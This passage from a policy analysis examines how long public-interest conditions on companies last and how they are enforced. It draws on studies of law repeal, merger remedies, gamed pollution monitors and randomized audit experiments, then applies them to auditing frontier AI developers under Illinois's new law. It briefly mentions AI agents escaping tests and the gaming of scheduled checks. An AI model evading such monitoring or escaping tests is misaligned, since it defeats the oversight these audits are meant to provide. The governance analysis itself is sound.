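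This conflict is easy to exaggerate, because the US government already taxes corporate profits at 21% and so has a financial interest in profitable companies without owning any shares. A stake differs because it ties the government to particular companies, and officials might award them contracts or write rules that burden their competitors. Equal stakes in every leading developer would reduce the temptation to favor one of them, but the government could still favor all of them over newcomers.

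Intel warned investors that the government would both be a large shareholder and make laws that affect the company. Lincicome (2026), in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, criticizes the "expansive, risky portfolio" that grew out of that deal. The Intel case is weak evidence for the objection, however, because officials dropped conditions in exchange for shares, and the administration already wanted fewer rules. Better evidence would come from comparing how strictly the government treated companies before and after it bought shares with how it treated similar companies it never held shares in.

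A government could reduce the conflict by placing the shares in an independent fund, barring the fund's managers from lobbying regulators, and publishing all contacts between them. These steps would also prevent officials from using the shares to supervise the company. If the government wants both a financial return and a veto over dangerous releases, it could put ordinary shares in the fund and give a golden share to a safety regulator.

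A new government could also reverse the arrangement. By August 2026, market strategists already expected Washington and the courts to scrutinize the administration's holdings more closely, according to Bloomberg's *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns* (2026).

### Substitutes for conditions, or support for them

Sewage, steel and chips are too different for these cases to show how much a regulator or a public shareholding helps a condition last. The two American deals are also little more than a year old, and neither has been through a change of president. But the cases do show that a permanent regulator does not guarantee timely action, since Thames Water accumulated its debt under one. They also show that public ownership can replace conditions instead of reinforcing them, since Intel's largest grant conditions disappeared as part of the deal that made the government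 a shareholder.

The state's powers to obtain information and forbid actions matter more than whether it owns shares. A 5% public stake on Intel's terms would give the government neither the power to appoint directors, which OpenAI's nonprofit has, nor the right to be told about AI agents escaping a test. The golden share in US Steel cost the government nothing and pays no dividends, yet it gave officials a quick way to hold the company to a promise.

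The rescue plan for Thames Water would go further by combining written promises, a permanent regulator and a golden share. Both the government and Ofwat would be able to enforce the promises, which could help if either lost interest. But 16 million people depend on Thames for water or sewage services, and ministers would still need a practical way to replace the new owners if they broke their promises. The golden share would be a more credible threat if Parliament first clarified when the government can put a failing company into special administration.

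## Statistical studies of repeal, remedies and monitoring

Statistical studies of federal laws, merger settlements, bank lending and air pollution give some indication of how often ordinary rules and conditions fail, which the individual cases of Thames Water, US Steel and Intel cannot.

### Measuring a rule's risk of ending

Researchers who study how long laws last use survival analysis, a method from medicine for studying how long patients live after a diagnosis. Its main quantity is the hazard, the chance that a rule still in force at the start of a year ends during that year. Suppose a legislature passes 100 rules, repeals 10 in the first year and repeals 9 of the remaining 90 in the second. The hazard is 10% in both years, even though fewer rules ended in the second.

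Many rules are still in force when a study ends. Survival analysis counts each of these as having lasted at least until then. Leaving them out would underestimate how long rules last, and treating them as permanent would overestimate it.

Studies of repeal usually report results as a percentage change in the hazard, which is easy to misread. For a rule with an 8% hazard every year, cutting the hazard by a quarter, to 6%, raises the chance that the rule lasts ten years from 43% to 54%.

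### How long federal laws last

In *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (LegBranch, 2010), the political scientist Jordan Ragusa described his study of when Congress formally repealed any provisions of landmark federal laws enacted from 1951 to 2006. The risk of such a repeal rose for about ten years after enactment and then fell steadily. It was about 25% lower when the two parties shared control of the government, and about 20% lower while the party that had passed the law still held at least one chamber of Congress.

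Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found a similar effect in *After Enactment* (2010), which tracked spending on every federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003. Changes in the partisan makeup of Congress strongly affected how long a program lasted and how much money it received.

The evidence on divided support at enactment is less consistent. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress was more likely to amend significant laws passed under divided government, or when the House and Senate were far apart ideologically, than those passed by a strong, unified coalition. Ragusa, however, found that laws passed under divided government were less likely to be repealed, though the difference appeared only after enough years had passed.

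Both results could be right, because an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. A compromise may leave both parties wanting to amend the law but give neither a reason to repeal it. If so, support from both parties would do more to keep a public-interest condition in force than to keep its exact terms unchanged.

Ragusa and Nate Birkhead later extended the work to repeals from 1877 to 2012. They found that repeals come in bursts, when the majority party is ideologically united and has just returned to power after a long time in the minority (LegBranch, *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, 2015). A party that has waited for decades has a long list of laws it wants to repeal. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* reports that control of both Congress and the White House was only a weak predictor by comparison.

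His main example is the Republican Congresses of the late 1990s, which repealed the Glass-Steagall Act's separation of commercial and investment banking, the main federal welfare program and the national speed limit. The first two laws were more than 60 years old and the third was about 20. Old laws can therefore still be repealed, even when the hazard of repeal falls with age.

It is also unclear why the hazard falls. Ragusa, like Patashnik, argues that people and companies come to depend on a law. But the average hazard would fall even if no law became more secure, because the fragile ones disappear first, as the earlier durability calculation showed. The difference matters for California's SB 53, which is little more than a year old. If laws become entrenched, supporters mainly need to defend it through its first decade. If the hazard falls only because weak laws drop out, surviving that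 decade would show that SB 53 had been strong all along, and defending it would not make it any stronger.

These studies compare laws under different political conditions, which were not randomly assigned. Laws passed under divided government differ in content from other laws because they include only what both parties could accept. Researchers can adjust for measured differences, such as policy area, but not for everything that made a law controversial.

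The partisan pattern suggests that deregulation threatens statutes more than a slow growth in industry influence does. But none of these results measures that influence directly, so an industry that works by persuading one party would not show up in them. Ragusa found little evidence that problem-solving explains repeals, and calls lawmakers' talk of fixing bad laws "cheap talk." That seems too strong, because a party may sincerely think a law is defective for years and repeal it only once it has the votes.

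*How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?*, a newer study, makes a better comparison, between referendums that barely passed and those that barely failed. The two groups should have been much alike before the vote. After 100 years, just under 80% of the measures that barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed, so winning a close vote made a difference of about 40 percentage points. The gap narrowed mostly in the first few decades, as voters or legislators adopted many of the failed measures.

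This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants a rule to last. But a measure that reaches the ballot has organized supporters, and politicians may be embarrassed to repeal a law that voters approved. An agreement between a company and an attorney general often has neither advantage.

### What a count of repeals leaves out

Ragusa counts a law as repealed if Congress removes a single provision. In 2010 he estimated that if Republicans won only the House, there was a 52% chance the next Congress would remove at least one provision of the new Affordable Care Act, which he guessed had about 1,300. Republicans did win only the House, and in April 2011 Congress repealed a tax-reporting requirement that even many Democrats disliked, with little effect on the law as a whole.

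Congress can also erode a provision without repealing it. The Affordable Care Act required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a penalty. In 2017 Republicans cut the penalty to $0 but left the requirement in the statute.

### Do merger remedies work?

Merger remedies are closer to public-interest conditions, because a company accepts them to get a deal approved. The FTC (2017) reviewed 89 merger orders it issued from 2006 to 2012. The orders affected 400 markets and required 79 divestitures (forced sales of part of a business) to 121 buyers. For 50 of the orders, FTC staff interviewed nearly 200 businesses and collected sales data from almost as many.

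The staff called a remedy a success if competition stayed at its level before the merger or returned to it within two or three years. If recovery took longer, they called the remedy a qualified success. By this standard, every sale of an ongoing business succeeded. Sales of selected assets, such as a factory or a product line, succeeded about 70% of the time. A whole business comes with staff, suppliers and customers, and a buyer of selected assets has to assemble whichever of these are missing.

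The FTC concluded that its remedies for vertical mergers, which join a supplier with its customer, also achieved their goals. Those remedies typically rely on promises about conduct, so this is some evidence that such promises can work. But there were only a handful of these orders, and the agency was evaluating its own work, largely from interviews. Its staff also had to judge what competition would have been like without the merger.

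The economist John Kwoka reached a much gloomier conclusion by looking at prices. *Merger Remedies* (Kwoka 2016) compiled published studies of individual mergers. Each study compared the price change for the merged companies' products with the change for similar products the merger did not affect. If a remedy fully worked, the merged companies' prices should not have risen more than those of the comparison products. Kwoka compared his results with those of a British research center that used the same method on 27 European mergers.

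| Mergers | Average price effect |
|---|---|
| US, all in Kwoka's sample | +7.2% |
| US, with a divestiture | +7.1% |
| US, with promises about conduct | +16.0% |
| Europe, all | +3.0% |
| Europe, approved without a remedy | +5.1% |
| Europe, approved with a remedy | +0.6% |

Kwoka attributes the American pattern to incentives. A divestiture creates an independent company that makes money by competing, so nobody has to supervise it. A promise about conduct requires the merged company to act against its own interests, and the company "will predictably try to circumvent or minimize" the promise.

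The American averages are weak evidence. Vita (2018), in *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, points out that they rest on six mergers with divestitures and four with conduct promises, and that Kwoka conceded three of the ten did not belong. Removing one of those three lowers the divestiture average from about 7% to 5.6%. Kwoka also gave no margin of error, and with only four conduct cases, a single extreme one can produce the whole result. For example, three price rises of 4% and one of 52% average 16%. Vita worked for the FTC, which Kwoka was criticizing, but anyone can check this objection.

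Agencies demand remedies for the mergers they consider most dangerous, so prices might have risen much more without the remedies. If a merger would have raised prices by 20% and the remedy held the rise to 7%, the remedy failed to restore competition but prevented most of the increase. Kwoka notes that agencies also tend to use conduct promises where a divestiture is impractical, as with airlines whose routes depend on a wider network. Those mergers may be harder to remedy. The European figures, which show almost no price rise after mergers with remedies, are a further reason to doubt that remedies generally fail.

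Kwoka's incentive argument does not depend on his averages, and the histories of AT&T and Live Nation support it. He also lists circumstances in which conduct promises work better, including simple, standardized products, physically separate business units, outside monitors and technology that does not change too quickly. An AI company can accept an outside monitor, but its products and technology fit the list badly.

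*Confronting Consummated Mergers* (Kwoka and Valletti, 2026) covers all 48 US enforcement actions from 2001 to 2023 that were brought after a merger was complete. In 44% of the cases, the assets that companies had to sell were no longer in the market two to four years later. Those assets were more likely to remain if the agency had acted quickly and if the buyer was an independent company instead of a startup or the original owner. The longer an agency waited, the more often it settled for promises about conduct alone.

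Kwoka and Valletti had no comparison group, so some of those assets might have left the market anyway. The pattern still supports the view that a government's bargaining power falls sharply once a deal closes.

### Bank lending where a duty lapsed

A duty can also remain in force but have no effect, because companies would have behaved the same way without it. The best test is a natural experiment, in which an outside event removes the duty in some places and leaves it in others.

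The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 encourages banks to serve low- and moderate-income neighborhoods. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, examiners rate each bank's record and consider the rating before they approve a merger, an acquisition or a new branch. The act therefore works much like a public-interest condition, except that it covers a whole industry and permanent regulators enforce it.

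A neighborhood qualifies if its typical income is below 80% of the figure for its metropolitan area. In 2013 the federal government redrew those areas, separating Philadelphia from several richer suburban counties. Suppose a neighborhood's typical income was $50,000 and the area's figure was $70,000. The neighborhood would qualify, at 71%. If the new boundary lowered the area's figure to $58,000, the neighborhood would rise to 86% and lose its coverage, even though its residents' incomes hadn't changed.

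One in three previously eligible neighborhoods around Philadelphia lost coverage this way, according to the Philadelphia Fed. Ding and Nakamura (2020), in *Don't Know What You Got Till It's Gone*, used the change to test whether the act affected lending. Banks covered by the act made over 10% fewer home purchase loans in these neighborhoods than they would have with continued coverage. Lenders outside the act replaced about half of the lost loans, but Ding and Nakamura found that these lenders relied more on federally insured mortgages that were riskier and cost borrowers more.

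The causal claim is strong because officials redrew the map for statistical purposes, without considering bank lending. The main weakness is that banks may have moved some loans from neighborhoods that lost coverage to others that still earned them credit. If a bank moves 5 loans from one neighborhood to another, the gap between the two grows by 10 even though total lending stays the same, so the comparison exaggerates the effect on total lending. The result also comes from one metropolitan area, and the neighborhoods that lost coverage were probably among the better-off of those that had qualified.

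It is nevertheless good evidence that the duty was changing what banks did. It also shows that little of the change had become habit. Banks had been subject to the act for more than 35 years, long enough to train loan officers and find good customers in these places, yet they cut back once lending there stopped earning them credit under the act.

A related study of small-business lending by Ding and coauthors found that losing coverage had a larger effect than gaining it. Banks can stop looking for borrowers immediately, but finding new ones takes time. If the same is true of other duties, a government that restores a condition its predecessor dropped will not fully undo the effect of dropping it.

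### Pollution on days when monitors are off

A duty may also affect conduct only while someone is watching. Under the Clean Air Act, many US air monitors record pollution only once every six days, on a schedule the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images, which cover all six days, to study pollution when the monitors were off.

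Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap grew to about 7% in periods when a county was close to breaking the federal limit, and there was almost no gap when the air was clean and a reading was unlikely to show a violation.

Zou compared the same places on different days, so permanent differences between cities cannot explain the result. The working week cannot explain it either, because a monitor that runs every six days runs once on each day of the week over 42 days. The weather does not follow the EPA's schedule, so it cannot explain the result either. The satellites measure particles in the whole column of air, not just the air people breathe, so the existence of a gap is more certain than its exact size.

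Cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests to Zou that local governments helped to coordinate the reductions. A county that exceeds the pollution limit faces costly federal requirements, so its officials have a reason to want low readings even if no company asks for help. This is the hidden-information problem that Laffont and Tirole described, with local governments keeping the facts from the federal government.

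Some local governments seem to have gone further and turned monitors off. In *What's Missing in Environmental Self-Monitoring?*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether monitors stopped recording on days when local officials had themselves forecast bad air. They began with a monitor in Jersey City that had stopped recording during a notorious traffic jam in 2013, and found that it sampled 33% less often on days with a pollution alert. They also checked more than 1,300 monitors nationwide and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

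The problem persisted in September 2025, when an EPA report described by Oil & Gas Watch found that sites sampling every three days had 9% more soot on days when their monitors were off. It also found that nearly 36% of intermittent sites had worse air on average on off days. The second figure is hard to interpret because about half the sites would have slightly worse air on off days by chance, even if nobody were gaming the schedule. It is worrying only if it counts differences too large to be luck. The report did not accuse any particular site of cheating.

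One remedy is to keep the schedule secret. When everyone knows the dates, the chance of detection is 100% on one day in six and zero on the other five. Taking the same number of readings on random dates makes the chance 17% every day. Similarly, an evaluator who visits an AI company on a date agreed months earlier may see unusually careful work. Access to ordinary records from the weeks between visits would help because, like the satellite data, they would cover the time when no check was scheduled.

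### Why one company's promise may be more fragile

Federal laws are harder to undo than most negotiated conditions, partly because more people must agree to the change. Ragusa found that repeal bills are less likely to pass than any other type of bill he examined. One reason is that a repeal restores whatever came before the law, which leaves little to bargain over, whereas the parties to an agreement can bargain over any clause.

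After the 2024 election, Ragusa judged that President Biden's Inflation Reduction Act and CHIPS Act had a good chance of surviving because powerful companies and many Republican districts benefited from them. In July 2025, Congress ended or shortened many of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy tax credits. Ragusa had named Intel as one of the CHIPS Act beneficiaries with billions to lose, but the company had no reason to defend the conditions attached to its subsidy. The Commerce Department later released Intel from many of those conditions. Studies of repeal would miss this change because the CHIPS Act was still in force.

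The Community Reinvestment Act gives regulators new leverage each time a bank applies to merge or open a branch, whereas an attorney general who approves a restructuring usually has that leverage only once. The act also covers thousands of banks, which outsiders can compare using public lending records, but there is no similar comparison group for a single AI company's promise to put safety first.

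Negotiated conditions may be less exposed to partisan attack than landmark laws. Ragusa argues that parties attack laws that belong to their rival's brand. Few voters have heard of the OpenAI agreement, so a new attorney general would gain little popularity by ending it. But for the same reason, few voters would object if OpenAI asked to be released from it.

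## Field experiments on auditors, inspections and public complaints

A condition does little unless someone notices when the company breaks it, even if the condition survives every election. Five field experiments tested ways of detecting violations. In each, factories, villages or workplaces were selected at random for extra scrutiny, so any systematic difference afterward probably came from the scrutiny. None involved an AI company, but the auditors in the first experiment had the same conflict of interest as Facebook's assessors, because the companies they checked also chose and paid them.

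### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The written safeguards appeared strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

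Audit prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) puts the cost of a proper audit of a typical textile plant at about $800, but factories reported paying about $480 on average. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200. An auditor who took every sample and reported the violations would have charged more than its competitors and been less welcome to factories.

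Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for two years. All 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, took part. A random half of them got a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund instead of payment from the factory.
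- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Toward the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at some factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that figure by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

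Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported violations more often where the new rules applied, so the false reports came largely from the auditors' incentives, not from a few dishonest firms.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance.

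The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a factory was less than 50% over a limit, but in more than 70% of cases when a factory exceeded the limit tenfold. Honest reports made little difference to a factory that could expect only a warning letter, which fits Becker's argument that detection deters only when the penalty is large enough.

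The average fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. It depends partly on very high readings from a few factories under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine because the same factories had records of violations. They tentatively put the new system's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300.

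### Why the four changes are hard to separate

Every factory in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show what any one change would have done alone. Testing each separately would have required many more factories.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who is paid a higher fee but not re-checked can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. With re-checks alone, auditors still have a reason to please the factory that might rehire them. Random assignment does not help if the fee is too low to pay for laboratory tests.

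The accuracy bonus began only in the second year, which provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, while reported pollution under the old system stayed flat. This supports Laffont and Tirole's proposal to reward overseers for reporting bad news. But the bonus started everywhere in the new system at once, so another change that year could have contributed to the jump.

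A government that copies only one of the four changes might therefore get most of the benefit or almost none.

### Extra inspections that changed little

The same four economists ran a second, overlapping experiment in Gujarat with the regulator's own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that they doubled the inspection rate at some factories, choosing the extra visits at random, and that the factories only slightly improved their compliance.

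According to the abstract of Duflo and colleagues' working paper, factories in the program were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited. But the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, those with emissions five times the limit.

Inspectors' discretion explains much of this result. Inspectors normally choose which factories to visit. Duflo and colleagues found that half of the factories received less than one visit a year, while those expected to pollute most might receive ten. Because the worst polluters already got most of the attention, many of the extra visits went to factories whose violations were too small to bring a serious penalty. In a 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection in the program cost a factory about half as much as an ordinary inspection.

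Duflo and colleagues also estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from simulating a statistical model based on the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits had a weak effect.

This result is consistent with the audit experiment, where random assignment was part of a successful package, because the two experiments randomized different decisions. The audit experiment assigned auditors at random, which stops a factory from choosing a lenient one. Inspecting factories at random makes no use of what inspectors already know about where the problems are. An evaluator at an AI company should likewise be free to investigate a suspicion, even if the evaluator was assigned at random.

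Inspectors with discretion over which companies to visit can use it to avoid friendly ones. A regulator could limit that risk by making a small share of visits random and comparing the results. If the random visits keep finding serious violations that the chosen ones missed, the inspectors are either badly informed or deliberately overlooking violations.

### Auditors and villagers in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) compared government audits with monitoring by ordinary people. The experiment covered 608 villages in East and Central Java that were building roads with public money, according to J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials. Some villages were told that the government was certain to audit their project, when the usual chance was 4%.

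To measure theft, Olken compared what village officials said they had spent on each road with engineers' independent estimates of the quantity and price of everything that went into it. The certainty of an audit reduced missing money from about 28% of spending to about 19%. The savings more than paid for the audits, but almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when officials knew that auditors were coming.

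Olken also tested monitoring by residents, both in villages that knew they would be audited and in villages that did not. Organizers invited many more residents to the meetings where officials accounted for the spending, and in some villages handed out anonymous comment forms. These efforts had little effect on average. An earlier version of *Monitoring Corruption* reports that they reduced missing wages but not missing materials. A laborer knows if officials recorded a higher wage than they paid, and has a personal reason to complain. Missing gravel is harder to spot, and everyone who uses the road shares the loss.

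The comment forms reduced theft where schools distributed them, but not where neighborhood leaders did. A company or a sympathetic official could similarly weaken a complaints system by controlling who hears about it.

The residents may also have relied on the auditors. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed Olken's experiment and found that residents' participation greatly reduced missing money in villages without an audit, but not in villages with one. They argue that a credible official audit discourages people from monitoring projects themselves, much as Olson's free-rider theory would predict. They made this comparison years after the original results were known, so it needs a new test. If the result holds up, adding watchdog groups to an official monitor, as tripartism recommends, may help less than the results of using each alone suggest.

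### Workplace inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency had randomly selected some employers in dangerous industries for inspection, which gave researchers a natural experiment. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the agency had not chosen.

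Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The size of the fall in injury rates is quite uncertain, since the data are consistent with anything from about 2% to 18%. Levine (2012) told Congress that the study had found no reduction in sales or credit ratings and no effect on employment or wages. This is evidence against the claim that inspections must reduce employment, although a study of this size could miss a small loss of jobs.

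It is not clear why random inspections worked in California but did little in Gujarat. One likely reason is that California's experiment compared an inspection with none, while Gujarat's compared more inspections with fewer. Another likely reason is that a safety inspector can order an employer to fix an unguarded machine at once, even if the employer is not among the worst offenders. Neither study tested these explanations.

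### Public complaints in China

Outsiders had more success in a nationwide experiment in China, where automatic monitors publish large factories' emissions. When a factory broke a pollution limit, volunteers complained either publicly on social media or privately, depending on the group to which the factory had been randomly assigned. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, found that public complaints to the regulator reduced violations by about 62%, while private ones had a smaller effect.

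Publicity seems to have made the difference, because a private complaint could point to the same violation. When the researchers increased the "likes" and "shares" on some public complaints, regulators became 40% more likely to reply in writing and 65% more likely to investigate on site, according to *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a summary by the Stanford research center SCCEI.

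Buntaine and colleagues tested whether regulators had merely moved their attention from one factory to another by varying the share of factories that received complaints in different areas. They found no sign that pollution rose at the factories nobody complained about. They concluded that public complaints made regulators worry less about economic growth and more about unrest over pollution.

The volunteers could cite a published reading above a legal limit, which the factory could hardly dispute. But when the Midas Project publicly complained about OpenAI's coding model, outsiders had no independent measurement that could settle the matter. Publicity is therefore likely to help most where a condition also requires the company to publish precise information.

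### What the experiments have in common

| Experiment | Who did the checking | What a bad finding could bring | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits | Private auditors whom factories neither chose nor paid | Closure or loss of utilities, mostly for extreme violations | False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the dirtiest factories cleaned up |
| Gujarat inspections | State inspectors, with extra visits at random | The same | Compliance rose slightly |
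| Indonesian roads | Government auditors | Public exposure and possible prosecution | Missing money fell by eight percentage points |
| Californian workplaces | State inspectors | Fines and orders to fix hazards | Injuries fell by 9.4% |
| Chinese factories | Automatic monitors and volunteers | Investigation by a regulator under public pressure | Violations fell by about 62% after public complaints |

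The company did not both choose and pay its checker in any of the successful cases. This is consistent with the idea that independence matters, but only the Gujarat audit experiment compared independent checkers with the usual arrangement. It is also the only one of the five that tested re-checking the checkers' work.

The evidence on penalties is mixed. Factories in Gujarat responded mainly where penalties were severe, and extra inspections that led mostly to minor citations achieved little. But in Indonesia and China, embarrassment was at least part of the threat. A company that depends on public trust may respond to a critical audit that the public can read, even if the fine is small.

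### How AI companies differ

The Gujarat experiment divided 473 factories, most of them textile plants, into two groups. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, and each has its own products, computer systems and safety policy, so a government could not learn much from comparing three companies under a new audit system with three under an old one. It could still assign auditors at random, which would prevent the companies from choosing lenient ones.

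AI risks are also harder to measure than smoke. If an auditor reports 140 milligrams of particles and an engineer finds 300, someone has probably made a mistake or lied, but two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. So a bonus for matching a second evaluator's answer might reward conventional opinions instead of accurate ones.

Re-checks would work better for factual claims, such as whether a company ran a promised test or kept its monitoring software on. They should also sample individual claims rather than whole audits. If five of an audit's 50 factual claims are false and each claim has a 20% chance of a re-check, the chance of catching at least one false claim is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Repeating one whole audit in five would give only a 20% chance, even if the second team missed nothing.

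The greatest difference may be political, since Gujarat's regulator helped design the audit experiment and was already willing to punish factories. In the year before the experiment began, about 10% of the factories that submitted audits had their water or electricity cut off at least once. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who repeated the readings might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

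A government that wants fewer rules could assign lenient auditors, stop paying for re-checks or ignore the reports. The experiments show how to make a condition effective while officials support it, but they don't test whether the checks would last under officials who do not support them.

### Illinois's audit law

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that the Trump administration strongly opposed any state laws of this kind. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

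New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement in the RAISE Act. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence." Industry influence plausibly explains the change, but the report does not show who asked for it.

From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an auditor every year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must be competent in AI safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Wilson Sonsini adds that the auditor must get access to all materials reasonably necessary, including the originals of documents the company published with redactions.

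But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. With a fixed fee, the auditor earns no more for a favorable report, but can still hope that one will help it get hired again next year. The law also does not appear to require anyone to re-check an audit.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a developer breaks its own safety framework. But the developer only has to send the state a redacted copy of the audit. It must keep the full version, and the attorney general could presumably demand it, but would first need a reason to suspect that the redactions hid something.

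The audit also measures a company mainly against promises it wrote itself. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with its section on safety frameworks. An honest auditor could therefore approve a company that keeps weak promises. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes a federal law that would address this by combining independent checks with minimum standards for every framework.

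### Proposals to audit the auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for auditing frontier AI companies. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). The audits would cover a company's security, internal use of models and decision-making, as well as its public products. Auditors would run tests in secure environments where the company could not watch or influence them.

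Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors," modeled on the board the United States created after Enron's collapse to oversee financial auditors. It would set standards, examine the quality of audits and revoke the accreditation of bad auditors. This resembles Gujarat's re-checks, but those independently repeated some of the tests, which is a stronger check than reviewing an auditor's work.

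They are less decided about who should pay auditors. They suggest insurers, a pool run by a regulator or an industry levy, but recommend none of these because there is so little evidence. They do call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Their caution is reasonable, but the Gujarat experiment already supports using a central pool rather than payment by the company, at least as part of a package.

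| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Re-checks | Penalty for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | 20% of readings | Severe for the dirtiest factories |
| Illinois law | The developer | No known requirement | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Not settled, with limits on shopping for auditors | Review by an oversight body | Depends on the law or contract behind the audit |
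| OpenAI's embedded assessments | OpenAI | None announced | None |

Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks the companies that sign it to undergo independent outside evaluations. Brundage and colleagues point out that this applies only if a company can find qualified evaluators. That exception could be large, since by their estimate only a few hundred people outside the companies work full time on evaluating the safety of advanced AI. These evaluators also need the companies' goodwill to get access to future models, so even one who takes no money from a developer has a reason to be lenient.

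Illinois already has part of what it would need to copy Gujarat more closely. Its emergency management agency can charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering the law. Lawmakers could extend that fee to pay for the audits, let the agency assign auditors from an approved list, and set aside some of the money for re-checks. They have until January 2028 to make these changes before the first audits, but developers have the same amount of time to try to get the audit requirement removed.
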